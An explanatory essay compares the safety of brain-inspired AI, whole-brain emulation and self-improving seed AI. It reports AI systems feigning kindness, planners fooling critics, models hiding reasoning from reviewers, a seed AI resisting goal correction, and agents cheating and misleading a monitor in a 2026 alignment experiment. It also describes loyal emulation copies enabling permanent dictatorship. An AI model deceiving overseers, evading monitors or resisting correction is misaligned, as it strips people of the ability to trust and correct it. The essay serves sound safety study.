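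Byrnes suspects that the answer involves what he calls "non-behaviourist" reward functions, which depend on what a person is thinking and not only on what they do or what happens to them. Such a reward might avoid the warehouse robot's loophole, because a plan to hurt the worker silently would be unpleasant to consider even if nobody could hear her. But this depends on reading the system's thoughts correctly, which is hard when the system has invented its own concepts. Reinforcement learning offers little guidance, because researchers have mostly studied how to maximise a reward function, and much less what it should contain.

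Even a perfect set of drives might not be enough, because Byrnes's formula for a kind AI is appropriate social instincts plus appropriate life experience. People who grow up in different cultures have systematically different ideas of a good life, and children raised in extreme neglect, as in some Romanian orphanages, show how badly human drives can develop without a normal upbringing. An AI would be unlikely to grow up with a human body in a human community. For example, a drive to be liked by the people around you might do good in a village, but it might do harm in an AI if its first social experience was online arguments.

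Byrnes thinks designers won't be able to predict how the AI will turn out from how people turn out, because it won't resemble people in every way. Its childhood will be unusual, neuroscientists may understand only the part of the circuitry that explains most social behaviour, and engineers may give the AI ten times as many neurons as a person. Designers would then need a theory of how drives and experience combine, which Byrnes describes as a textbook nobody has written.

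Byrnes argues that without the drives, the popular suggestion of raising the AI in a loving family would work about as well as raising a wolf or a chimpanzee in one, and experiments with those animals sometimes end in serious injury. Yudkowsky had earlier made the same objection, that children respond to kind parents because evolution built that response into them, and somebody would have to design it into an AI. In a 2017 paper that Byrnes recommends, Jilk and colleagues propose a better order, with the drives installed first and the family provided afterwards.

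Byrnes thinks that would probably work but might be too slow. If a brain-inspired AI could learn 1,000 times as fast as a person, it could do 20 years' worth of learning in about a week. But 3,000 hours of conversation with a human carer would take at least 18 weeks, and a team might need to repeat the training many times. Several copies could talk to different people at once and pool what they learned. Byrnes also suggests that the AI could learn mainly by watching videos of people, with its designers choosing whom it admires.

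A good childhood might not determine an AI's lasting values. Adults who move away from home often adopt habits and beliefs that suit them better than those their parents taught them, and an AI that never stops learning could do the same. Byrnes therefore considers the reward function and the real world the main long-term influences. He adds that childhood could still matter a great deal for an AI that takes irreversible actions early on or can lock in its first desires by editing its own code.

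### How far modular design would help

A system made of parts with defined interfaces seems easier to supervise than one large network. People could watch what passes between the parts, check plans separately from values, and draw on what psychologists already know about minds organised in this way. These hopes are reasonable for Soar, whose rules people can read and delete. Byrnes's design would keep most of its knowledge in a learned model, and he warns against expecting interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, to make it safe. He gives four reasons:

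1. People may never understand some of what the system has learned. A charismatic salesperson relies on thousands of habits that neither she nor anyone else could put into words.
2. Even if careful study could explain one item in the learned model, there would be millions of them.
3. The system would keep learning, so an explanation could soon be out of date.
4. Pausing it for repeated inspections would slow it down, and a more careless company could let its own system run at full speed.

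The scorecard between the two subsystems is the most promising interface to monitor. It carries hundreds or thousands of signals instead of millions, and each has a fixed meaning, which partly answers the second and third objections. But the scorecard shows only how the system rates a plan, not the plan itself. An engineer who saw a strong prediction of social approval could not tell whether the AI was about to help someone or deceive them convincingly. To find out, she would have to interpret the learned model, where the first objection applies in full.

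Adding a separate critic, trained to recognise harmful plans and able to veto them, raises a related difficulty. The planner would keep proposing plans until one passed, either because it was harmless or because the critic failed to recognise the harm. A more inventive planner would find more harmful plans that the critic fails to recognise.

Using another AI as the inspector doesn't remove the problem. Byrnes imagines a system that has spent six months developing a strategy for a new company. A weaker AI that checked one decision in a thousand would not understand that decision without learning most of what led to it. By then it would have absorbed many of the same new ideas, and whatever had changed the first system's goals might change the inspector's too.

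An AI's familiar psychology could mislead people. When someone is consistently kind, others usually infer that the kindness is real, and they are usually right because nearly everyone has social drives. That inference would fail for a brain-inspired AI without those drives, which could understand people's feelings without caring about them. Byrnes cites reports that empathy lessons for psychopaths mainly taught them to fake empathy. An observer might therefore be safer with an AI that seemed alien than with one that had human charm but didn't care about people.

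His fourth objection concerns competition, and modular design does little to answer it. An interface that software could monitor without pausing the system would reduce the burden of inspection, but only for the checks that engineers had learned to automate. Byrnes supports interpretability research, but his objections show why it can't be the whole plan. They apply whether a brain-inspired system would be easier or harder to read than a language model.

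### Goals and reviews in plain language

Herd thinks agents built from language models could avoid some of these problems, because their makers can state goals in ordinary language and read the agents' plans. In the payroll example, the manager could tell the agent to find the error without changing anyone's pay or opening medical records. Before the agent acted, its program could have a second model check the plan against those instructions, then pass doubtful cases to a person. Nobody would have to express "medical records" as a reward function, since the model already uses the phrase much as people do.

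In *My research agenda and work*, Herd expects what he calls "loosely brainlike AGI", meaning language models with added human-like cognitive abilities. These systems would share some functions with Byrnes's design, such as planning and lasting memory, but their knowledge and much of their behaviour would still come from text. Herd's case is therefore about a different kind of system. It shows that an AI can have separate modules and readable plans without being built around an unsolved reward function, as long as its central language model is trustworthy enough to follow instructions.

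The review also works only if the written plan reflects what the model is doing, and results from 2026 cast doubt on this. In OpenAI's harness, Astra did nearly as well at the ARC games with reasoning effort set to none as at any other setting, so strong performance no longer requires long written reasoning. Some of Astra's notes were in a shorthand that seemed private, and Claude could use the idea of a spider without writing the word. None of these experiments measured how often a reviewer would miss a harmful plan, but together they suggest that as models improve, they can do more of their work in ways that a reader of the text won't see.

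Tools such as Anthropic's Jacobian lens could recover only part of what is missing. Developers could also make things worse by training a model to avoid plans that the reviewer rejects. Only some of the resulting improvement would be real, because the model would also learn to word plans so that they pass, which is another form of the warehouse robot's loophole.

### Why language models behave well, according to Byrnes

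Many people find Byrnes's warnings hard to believe because current language models mostly seem helpful. He agrees that they do, and *Foom & Doom 2* largely tries to explain why this is weak evidence about brain-inspired AI.

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict human text, and its prediction also serves as its output. If people in some situation usually write something considerate, the model does too. Byrnes calls this a "magical transmutation of observations into behavior" because nothing like it happens in a brain. A boy who sees a classmate skateboarding learns what skateboarding looks like. Whether he takes it up depends on what he wants, and he may avoid it if he despises the classmate. People imitate only when they have some reason to, and Byrnes traces all such reasons back to reward.

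He attributes about 99% of a language model's competent behaviour to imitation, and illustrates this with rough figures for the chance that a model produces a correct proof of a difficult theorem:

| Stage of training | Chance of a correct proof |
|---|---|
| Before any training | 10⁻⁵⁰ |
| After pretraining | 0.1% |
| After training on human or AI feedback | 1% |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable problems | 30% |

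Pretraining doubles the chance of success about 156 times, and everything afterwards doubles it only about 8 more times, so imitation accounts for 95% of the doublings in Byrnes's example. Byrnes says the numbers are partly invented, so they illustrate his claim but aren't evidence for it. Late doublings may also matter more than early ones, since a model that succeeds at a proof 30% of the time is useful and one that succeeds 0.1% of the time mostly isn't.

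If the claim is roughly right, later training mostly selects among patterns already in human writing. In that writing, someone who acts kindly usually stays kind when circumstances change. Training on feedback removes rude or incoherent answers, but it can't distinguish a kind model from one that acts kindly only until it has a better option. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers is riskier, because it rewards success however the model achieves it. Byrnes cites users' reports that newer reasoning models lied and cheated more than older ones.

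A brain-inspired AI would have none of this protection, because it would learn all its behaviour from reward. It might watch millions of people being kind and learn only that people are kind and how to take advantage of it. Byrnes therefore expects its good behaviour to be a pretence unless someone solves the reward-function problem first. Besides the absence of imitation, this conclusion requires that the AI plan far enough ahead to see the value of pretending, and that its testers fail to notice earlier, clumsier attempts.

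### Replies to the imitation argument

Several replies concern how people would build such a system in practice. In the comments, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disputes Byrnes's account of his views. He agrees that language models and systems like MuZero can differ greatly in how hard they are to align, but he expects developers to move gradually from one to the other, probably by using language models as components. He also expects interpretability, training on feedback and methods for controlling untrusted AI to transfer, and he expects a weaker version of any new system to appear before a fully capable one.

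Another commenter suggests using those weaker versions for research. Developers could start with a language model and add more reinforcement learning, longer memory and continual learning one at a time, checking after each step whether their safety methods still worked. The commenter accepts that the last step would be frightening because it would combine all the dangerous abilities for the first time. The proposal is a good reply to the claim that nothing learned from language models will carry over, because it would produce evidence about the mechanisms that worry Byrnes. It helps much less if someone finds the brain's learning algorithm and uses it to train a system from scratch.

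Other replies concern the reward function. Developers already train models to judge behaviour against instructions in ordinary language, and such a model could serve as the reward function in place of a few lines of code. One commenter argues that judging is usually easier than doing, and that spam filters and peer reviewers work well in practice. Another notes that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 visibly gamed tasks after its release, and that Claude 4 did this much less after Anthropic had worked on the problem.

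Byrnes has two answers. The first is that language models need only gentle correction. If developers train one too hard against a learned reward model, it produces meaningless text that scores well, such as one repeated word, and becomes less capable. A brain-inspired AI would need strong pressure from its reward function to learn anything, so flaws in that function would shape a competent agent. The second is that developers improved spam filters and fixed problems in Claude by noticing failures and correcting them, but an AI that waits for a chance to escape human control may fail visibly only once.

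His answers are convincing if the judge sees only behaviour, but less decisive if it can also examine the AI's thoughts. Such a judge is close to what he wants from a non-behaviourist reward function. Neither he nor his critics know how to build one that a capable learner couldn't fool.

*How hard a problem is alignment* takes the more hopeful view. Its author has become less worried over the past five years, mainly because of the properties of language models and progress in aligning them, and guesses that the work is 10% to 20% done. Much of that estimate would not apply to an AI that learned from reward alone. Byrnes doubts that avoiding brain-inspired AI would preserve the alignment advantage of language models. He doesn't expect language models to reach human level, but if they do, he thinks it will be through much more reinforcement learning and continual learning, which would weaken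 the influence of human text.

Researchers could test that prediction before anyone builds a brain-inspired AI. They could train copies of one language model with increasing amounts of reinforcement learning, then give each copy chances to cheat that appear unobserved. If hidden cheating rose steadily even when the training tasks had no exploitable flaws, that would greatly strengthen Byrnes's explanation. No increase would favour Greenblatt, though Byrnes would reply that a sufficiently capable model might recognise the test.

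## Aligning emulated humans and self-improving systems

Emulating a person doesn't require writing down what she cares about. Her love for her children and her dislike of cruelty are stored in her brain, so a faithful copy of the brain would have them too. This avoids the reward-function problem, and Eth expects a correctly built emulation to be generally safe even if little AI safety work precedes it.

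### Values that nobody has to specify

Eth also expects emulations to be much easier to screen than de novo AI, because psychologists and psychiatrists already know how to look for antisocial tendencies in people. A project could choose someone with a long record of decent conduct, then ask her friends whether the copy seems like her.

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes more thorough tests, including staged situations and direct observation of the running software. For example, a team could save the emulation's state, offer her a bribe, restore the saved state and offer a larger bribe. They could repeat this a thousand times without her remembering any earlier offer, which no employer could do with a job applicant.

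Even these tests might miss something, because a copy who suspected she was being tested could behave well until the test was over, and neuroscientists can't read an intention from a recording of 86 billion neurons. The copy would also have one person's values, including that person's grudges and prejudices.

The moral status of emulations affects how much testing is acceptable. If an emulation can suffer, every staged threat causes real fear, and restoring a saved state erases how the emulation has developed since the save. A project that took this seriously would run fewer tests and so would know less about the emulation before trusting it.

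### A copy with slightly wrong learning rules

An early emulation could easily have slightly wrong rules for how neurons change over hours and days. Small chemical differences can matter a great deal. Sleep loss disrupts the process that makes new memories last, partly by interfering with protein production. People who differ by a single amino acid in the enzyme COMT have measurably different styles of thinking.

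Most people who sleep badly or take sedatives keep their values, which supports Eth's view that the brain tolerates minor mistakes. But faulty software could put an emulation into a state that no living brain, however tired, has ever been in. A tired person can also recover by sleeping, while an emulation with a faulty rule for storing memories would store them badly every night.

The fault would be hard to catch because the copy would start with the original woman's values and could pass any test of them on her first day. The faulty rule would alter her only as she learned, so the effects might take months to appear. Even at the fivefold speed that djbinder's 2026 memo considers practical, a year of her life would take 73 days and cost about $70 million on the memo's central estimate, so a project in a hurry might stop testing after a week.

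Programmers might also use machine learning to fill gaps in their knowledge, adjusting an unknown rule until the emulation performed well. Because it is easier to measure how well a mind solves problems than whether it is still the same person, the result could be a capable mind with fewer of the original woman's values. That would move the project back towards brain-inspired architectures, the lowest point on Eth's safety curve.

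### A copy that edits herself

Suppose the copy is accurate and the woman, a programmer, decides to improve her own mind. Eth acknowledges that every modification risks value drift, a gradual change in what a mind cares about. He expects emulations to avoid changes that would turn them into people they didn't want to be. She could try each change on a second copy and adopt it only if she approved of the result.

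This precaution works only for effects she notices and objects to. If she increases her working memory, she might become quicker at her job and slightly less patient with her sister, and decide the trade is worth it. The edited version, who cares a little less about patience, then judges the next change. After fifty changes, each version would have approved the next, but the woman who was scanned might have rejected the last one immediately. She could keep a copy of her original self to judge the changes, but the original might be unable to follow the arguments of a much cleverer successor.

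Djbinder doubts that an emulated person would be more trustworthy than a well-tested AI. Developers can see more of what happens inside a language model than inside an emulation, and will have put far more effort into designing, aligning and testing it. People are not always trustworthy, and even a perfect copy of a person would face circumstances that no human has experienced. Making the copy much smarter would be a far larger intervention than giving someone a drug, and its effects would probably be harder to interpret than those of changing an AI whose structure people designed.

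Much depends on how good the tests of the AI are, since a model can do some of its reasoning without writing it down. The emulation also comes with decades of evidence about how the original woman treated other people. Djbinder's doubt is most convincing for a copy who has edited herself or run for years, because she may no longer resemble the woman the evidence is about.

### Copies selected for productivity

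In *The Age of Em*, which Eth summarises, Robin Hanson describes a period when renting an emulation is generally cheaper than hiring a person. Companies copy whichever emulations are most profitable. Hanson expects most emulations to be smarter, more patient and more focused on work than people today, and sees at least weak evidence that they would be more law-abiding and trustworthy. Eth accepts that market forces would presumably outweigh any preference for uploading especially ethical people.

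Selection can change a population's values even if every copy is perfect. Suppose a company runs 1,000 emulations, ten of whom care only about work. The ten earn enough to increase their number by 20% every two weeks, while the other 990 earn just enough to keep theirs steady. After a year, the descendants of the ten are the majority, although no individual's values have changed.

Shulman expected competition to favour emulations who were willing to die. A company could save an emulation when she was most alert, copy her for a one-hour job, delete the copy and start a fresh one for the next. He thought this might multiply output several times. A company could also train thousands of copies in different ways, keep the best as a template and delete the rest. Emulations who accepted deletion would be more profitable, so an unregulated market would favour what he called superorganisms, groups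 of related copies whose members would sacrifice themselves for shared aims. If a change to the software raised output but risked driving emulations insane or altering their values, competitors might have to adopt it to survive.

This would require emulations much cheaper than the ones djbinder priced.

### Loyal copies and concentrated power

Eth argues that emulation is unlikely to lead to an immediate takeover, since billions of people already have human-level intelligence and none of them has taken over the world. But would-be dictators depend on soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Shulman describes how copying emulations could remove this obstacle. Whoever controlled the technology could test an emulation until they were sure of her loyalty, then use billions of copies to staff the army, the bureaucracy and the police, perhaps with one copy watching each resident. Replacing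 each copy with a fresh one after a short period of work would prevent her loyalties from drifting.

Shulman noted that such a force could uphold a democratic constitution or enforce a treaty, but could also make totalitarianism permanent. A dictator could select obedient people using the same tests that a careful project would use to find honest ones. This danger, too, depends on how much computing power each emulation needs. Djbinder calculated that the world's expected stock of AI chips at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 emulations if used for nothing else, which is far too few to staff an army.

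Legal protection for emulations would have mixed effects on safety. A ban on deleting them would make it harder to maintain a force of identical, loyal copies, and less profitable to breed emulations for productivity. It would also prevent a careful project from resetting a copy whose values had begun to drift.

### Why a seed AI's first goals matter most

An AI that redesigns itself has to judge each new design by its current goals. Suppose a hospital uses such an AI to shorten waiting times, and its developers score it on the waits in the hospital's records. The AI tells clerks not to register patients until a doctor is nearly free, so the recorded wait falls to 10 minutes while patients stand in the corridor for an hour. The developers notice and propose a corrected goal, under which the AI would reduce the real wait to 40 minutes and record it honestly. The recorded wait would then rise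 from 10 minutes to 40, so the correction is a change for the worse by the AI's current goal. If the AI can plan that far ahead, it has a reason to resist the correction and to build successors that keep the original goal.

The same reasoning would protect good goals. An AI that wanted patients to be seen quickly would try to build successors that wanted this too. The first version's goals could therefore shape those of every later version, and people could correct the first version most easily because it is the weakest. An emulated person would protect her values less consistently, since people sometimes want to change their own. She would be less likely to preserve a fault deliberately, but her values would be more likely to drift.

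A system that wants to keep its goal may still fail to do so. Yampolskiy discusses agents that might rewrite themselves to get more reward, even to their own detriment, if they valued the reward signal more than the results it was supposed to measure. He also asks whether some parts, such as the goals and the code that checks new versions, should stay the same in every generation, like stretches of DNA that related species share. Keeping the goals unchanged would be easier if they were in a separate reward function than if they were in a language model's weights, but it would also preserve the hospital's mistake.

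Goal preservation is a smaller concern now because people at AI companies decide what each new model should learn. It would become more serious if the companies let models choose the training data and write the tests for their successors.

### Why a system cannot prove its own reasoning sound

A cautious designer might allow the AI to install a successor only after proving that the successor is safe. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, limits this plan. Let T be the AI's proof system, and suppose it can handle ordinary arithmetic. By the theorem, if T can prove the statement "if T proves P, then P is true", then T can prove P itself.

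If a system T could prove its own soundness, it could prove the statement "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, T could then prove 0 = 1, so it would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore can't prove its own soundness.

To see why this matters for successors, suppose an AI controls the gates of a dam. It wants to install a faster version that uses the same proof system and opens a gate only after proving that this is safe. The current AI might reason as follows:

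1. If the successor opens the gate, T has proved that opening it is safe.
2. If T has proved that opening it is safe, then it is safe.
3. Therefore, if the successor opens the gate, it is safe.

The second step assumes that T is sound about this gate. By Löb's theorem, the current AI can prove that step only if it can already prove that opening the gate is safe. It would have to work out the successor's decisions in advance, which removes much of the reason to build a faster successor. The AI might be able to approve a successor with a weaker proof system, since T can prove some weaker systems sound. But that successor's own successor would need a still weaker system, and so on.

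The theorem rules out one kind of guarantee, but self-improvement could still be safe without it. For neural networks, the more immediate problem is that nobody knows how to express "this model is safe" as a precise mathematical statement. A proof would also cover only one version of the code. Yampolskiy suspects that adapting the proof to a slightly modified version would be easier than starting again, but developers currently have to rely on tests.

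### Errors that pass from one generation to the next

Yampolskiy compares undetected faults in self-improving software to mutations. A fault that doesn't harm performance is hard to notice, so later versions may keep it and build on it. Eventually the accumulated faults could affect how the system judges its successors. Even if each generation has a 98% chance of passing on the intended goals, the chance that the goals survive 20 generations is about 67% (0.98²⁰), assuming no later generation repairs a fault.

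Developers could ask AI systems to look for these faults, but *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) gives reasons to expect systematic errors in alignment research done by AI. Training agents to satisfy human reviewers removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. The agents' mistakes may not resemble human ones, and some of their arguments may be too hard for people to evaluate. Models that share weights and training data may also make the same mistakes. Three independent reviewers who each miss a fault 10% of the time will all miss it in 0.1% of cases, but three copies of one model with the same blind spot could all miss it in 10% of cases.

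### Automated alignment researchers

Later generations might also repair faults, and AI companies have begun to test this. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* asked whether models that help to build their successors could also help to align them. In the experiment, Claude looked for ways to use weaker models to teach stronger ones. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* tested whether Claude Opus 4.8 could train ten known faults out of small open models.

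For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. A separate copy of Opus 4.8 checked the code and rejected any method that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and another program scored the model. All five agents could see the results and build on one another's code.

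The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A method that raised a score from 0.5 to 0.8 closed 60% of the gap to a perfect score of 1. Each fault had three to five tests, and the researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, which gives zero if any test shows no improvement. They also disqualified methods that significantly reduced performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

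| Fault | What the model does | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a substitute for the user's real goal | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it reads | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Answers harmful requests in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets someone's demographic group affect its answer | 60% |
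| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief | 26% |

The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen, and on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They reduced nearly all the faults that appeared in Petri, a tool that stages conversations to provoke bad behaviour. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimise only one test, the improvement did not generalise.

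For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the faults. Each had up to eight hours. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. On deception, Anthropic reports that the automated methods closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while the average human proposal closed 20%. Claude's best method was only about 20% better than the best human proposal.

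Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is biased in the agents' favour. The researchers couldn't test their ideas and revise them, while the automated result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. But the agents did not seem to need human direction. They did no better in 30 further runs that started from a researcher's idea than in 30 runs where they chose their own. They also cost about $4 an hour, against $150 for a researcher.

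A further experiment came closer to recursive self-improvement. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet closed 65% of the safety gap in about 60 hours, using only about 2,400 examples. The released Opus 4.8, after the full training, closed 72%. However, Sonnet was optimising Petri results, so Petri was no longer the independent test it had been for the small models.

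A monitor found the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a lucky score. In eight cases, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden step. The researchers reported no methods from these attempts. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most of the cheating because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning, but warns that future models might not.

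The results show that self-improvement can advance alignment as well as ability when people can measure the fault. They are less reassuring about the errors that worry Bowkis and colleagues, because nobody can test for a fault they haven't noticed. Some serious faults may appear only during days of work, so each experiment would take far longer than 30 minutes. Chen and colleagues therefore think alignment could improve more slowly than ability, where feedback is easier to get. They also did not check whether the fixes survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which could undo them.

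### The three routes compared

A seed AI can have any design, but the last row assumes a de novo system, such as a language model, that helps to build its successors.

| Route | Source of values | Ease of inspection | Speed of change | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-inspired architecture | A reward function and the system's experience | The reward code is readable, but most of what the system learns is not | Learns continuously, perhaps much faster than a person | A flawed reward function produces a capable mind that is indifferent to people |
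| Whole-brain emulation | The person scanned | Psychological tests apply, but recordings of neurons are hard to interpret | At most about five times human speed at first, though copying and selection could change a population quickly | Values drift, or a small group gains power through loyal copies |
| Seed AI | The first version's goals, plus whatever people train into later versions | Tests can find known faults, but each new version needs checking again | Limited by training runs now, but potentially the fastest | Later versions keep a mistaken goal or an undetected error |

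## Which route would be safest to reach first

Eth ranks whole-brain emulation as the safest kind of human-level AI, but people who reached it first would probably go on to build de novo AI. Because de novo AI doesn't copy the brain, it wouldn't inherit the brain's limits and could become much more powerful. Bostrom's two-transition argument in *Superintelligence* starts from this point. If de novo AI comes first, the world goes through one dangerous transition. Emulations might follow, but more powerful AI would already exist. If emulations come first, the world has to survive both their arrival and the later arrival of de novo AI.

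### Comparing two risks with one

Let A be the chance of catastrophe if de novo AI comes first. Let E be the chance of catastrophe when emulations arrive, and D the chance when de novo AI arrives in a world that already has emulations. Reaching emulation first is safer if:

E + (1 − E)D < A

The factor 1 − E appears because the second transition happens only if the world survives the first. Suppose, for illustration, that A is 40% and E is 10%. If emulations help enough to bring D down to 30%, the total risk is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 37%, so emulation first is slightly safer. If they bring D down only to 35%, the total is 41.5%, which is higher than the original 40% even though emulations made de novo AI less dangerous.

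Rearranging the inequality shows how much help is enough. D has to be lower than A by more than E(1 − A)/(1 − E). With E still at an invented 10%, the break-even points are:

| Risk if de novo AI comes first (A) | Break-even value of D | Reduction emulations must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 10 points |
| 20% | 11.1% | 8.9 points |
| 40% | 33.3% | 6.7 points |
| 60% | 55.6% | 4.4 points |
| 86% | 84.4% | 1.6 points |

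Someone who expects de novo AI to go badly should therefore accept the extra transition for quite a small benefit, because the added risk matters less when failure is already likely. But an extra transition that is itself 10% risky offers no gain to someone who puts the risk of de novo AI at 10%.

Between these extremes, the answer depends mostly on D. With A at 40% and E at 10%, raising D from 10% to 40% increases the total from 19% to 46%. With D at 30%, raising E from 5% to 15% increases the total only from 33.5% to 40.5%. Anyone arguing for emulation first therefore needs a good explanation of how emulations would help people build de novo AI safely.

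### What emulations could do for the second transition

Salamon (2011), in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, proposed three mechanisms:

- **Preparation:** People could use existing psychology to choose whom to scan, and to design institutions in which emulations do best by behaving well.
- **Monitoring:** Emulations could run fast and in many copies, which would make it easier to keep watch on later, less humanlike AI.
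- **Understanding:** Fast emulations would supply more research thinking for each unit of computing power. Designers could then rely on theory instead of "brute force", which means using huge amounts of computation to find a design they don't understand.

Eth adds that public debate about whom to scan would probably favour unusually ethical people, at least at first. Emulations could also teach human values to a de novo AI, because they could give it far more feedback in a month than biological people can. He concludes that if a team of highly competent emulations couldn't build de novo AI safely, biological humans would be even less likely to succeed.

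That conclusion is about two teams working under the same conditions, which emulations would change. In the online discussion of the 2011 workshop, one participant objected that researchers building unsafe AI would gain as much time as those trying to make it safe. Emulation would then help only if careful researchers controlled more of it than careless ones. Eth acknowledges that the fiercely competitive economy Hanson describes could lead companies to skip safeguards. Salamon's third mechanism partly answers the participant's objection, since a general shift from brute force to theory would favour researchers who understand what they are building.

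The cost estimates from 2026 weaken much of this. Eth relied on Hanson's estimate that emulations might typically think 1,000 times as fast as people. In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, djbinder puts the practical limit at about five times human speed. With 1% of the AI chips the memo expects to exist at the end of 2027, a project could run about 50 emulations. At top speed they would do as much thinking as 250 people, but hiring 250 researchers would cost a government far less.

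The third mechanism fares worst, because emulations would supply far less thinking per unit of computing power than AI models. The 20,000 chips that one emulation needs could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading model. Engineers might shrink an emulation by training a smaller neural network to imitate it. Djbinder thinks this could work for the next few seconds of someone's behaviour, but is much less confident that the copy would stay faithful over months or years, which would be necessary if people relied on its values. Salamon's first mechanism is unaffected, because it doesn't depend on speed or price.

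### Bostrom's conditions and the 2011 workshop

*Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of a later part of Bostrom's book, reports that he thinks reaching emulation first would probably reduce the risk of the first transition. He finds the overall effect unclear once the second transition, to de novo AI, is included. He gives several reasons the second might be milder. De novo AI would have less of an advantage over emulations, which would already be fast and numerous. The cognitive gap between the AI and its controllers would be smaller. The group that developed emulation might also have a long enough lead to build de novo AI without interference from rivals.

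Bostrom also doubts some of the supposed advantages of emulations. Psychologists would understand modified emulations less well than they understand ordinary people, and engineers can design an AI to be easy to understand. A company might produce an emulation that works but isn't faithful enough to keep a person's values. A slower transition would give people more time to react, but it would also make several rival powers more likely to end up with advanced AI, which he thinks would be bad.

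The summary lists the views that would make someone more favourable to promoting emulation:

- They are pessimistic that biological humans will learn to control advanced AI.
- They worry less about brain-inspired AI, about a second transition and about an outcome with several rival powers.
- They expect emulation and de novo AI to arrive at about the same time.
- They want superintelligence to arrive neither very early nor very late.

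The first condition matches the bottom rows of the table, where a little help is enough. The third condition presumably matters because extra funding can't change which of two technologies arrives first if they are decades apart.

People interested in these questions had seemed to favour emulation. Salamon reports an informal poll at a workshop during the 2009 Singularity Summit, in which the vast majority thought emulation would allow a safer start to the age of human-level AI. Participants in the 2011 workshop gave roughly a 14% chance of a good outcome if de novo AI came first. If every other outcome counted as a catastrophe, A would be 86%, and emulations would need to reduce the second risk by only about 1.6 points.

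Even so, the group's best guess was that humanity should not accelerate emulation technology. The group treated time as the tiebreaker, because work on emulation would, if anything, bring superintelligence sooner, and the participants thought the world would be less prepared if it arrived earlier. The same reasoning also counts against accelerating de novo AI, as one of the organisers agreed in the online discussion. The participants acknowledged many shortcomings in how the workshop collected their estimates.

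The 2009 poll and the 2011 advice can both be right, because the poll was about whether the world would be safer if emulation arrived, and the advice was about what would happen if people tried to develop it. An attempt could fail or produce something else.

### When funding for emulation produces brain-inspired AI

The workshop expected brain-inspired AI to come before emulation, and Bostrom warns that people who try to build emulations may end up with brain-inspired AI instead. Money spent on emulation could therefore deliver the kind of AI at the lowest point of Eth's safety curve. Let s be the chance that a successful push produces brain-inspired AI first, and N the risk of catastrophe if it does. The risk of the whole policy is then:

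sN + (1 − s)(E + (1 − E)D)

Suppose emulations are very helpful, so that D is only 20% and the risk with emulation first is 28%, compared with 40% for de novo AI. Suppose also that N is 60%. These numbers are again invented. If s is 25%, the policy is still worthwhile, with a risk of 36%, but if s is 50%, the risk rises to 44%. The policy breaks even when s is 37.5%. Above that, funding emulations increases the risk, even though reaching emulation first would be safer than reaching de novo AI first.

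The forum post *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* takes this argument further. It accepts that a true human emulation would be welcome, but argues that any project that produced one must already have produced something dangerous. If a team emulated a mouse as a test, someone else with no interest in reproducing a human being could take the simulated cortex, enlarge it enormously and train it with ordinary machine learning. On this view, emulation research does harm at every stage until it succeeds completely, and it is much more likely to stop partway.

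One commenter replied that AI companies have no trouble improving their systems, so a leak from emulation research would hardly matter. The author answered that this undermines the reason for wanting emulations. Emulations could help prevent a disaster only if they could do something important that companies' AI couldn't, such as quickly increasing their own intelligence. In that case, the research would have put that ability on a computer before it produced a trustworthy person. This is a good answer to anyone who wants emulations for their abilities, but it has less force if their main value is that people trust them.

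Byrnes agrees that projects aimed at complete emulation are probably harmful, but makes an exception for mapping the wiring of whole brains. He thinks the cortex runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm, so researchers can study its circuits in small samples, and a complete map would add little that could help someone copy it. The steering subsystem, by contrast, contains a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, and neuroscientists carefully characterise about ten more each year, a rate at which covering them all would take centuries. A complete map would help them decide which groups to study first, including any that produce compassion.

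The author replies that publishing such a map would probably also make partial emulations easier. The author doesn't trust funders to tell good projects from bad ones, because people have often justified dangerous AI research by promising that it would advance safety more than ability. The author compares this to a used-car lot that probably has a bargain somewhere, but where the buyer can't tell which car it is.

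Experience with wiring maps supports Byrnes's view of the danger. A detailed map of the fruit fly's motion-detecting circuit did not settle which of two algorithms the circuit uses, so a map of the cortex might not reveal its learning rule either. But this also makes a map less useful for Byrnes's purpose, since it wouldn't reveal how compassion works. He accepts that the data would need interpreting, and says he has ideas about what to look for. Byrnes and the post's author also differ in their aims. Byrnes will accept a small chance of bringing human-level AI forward in exchange for progress on alignment, while the post's author puts much more weight on delaying it.

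### Tools that might favour emulation

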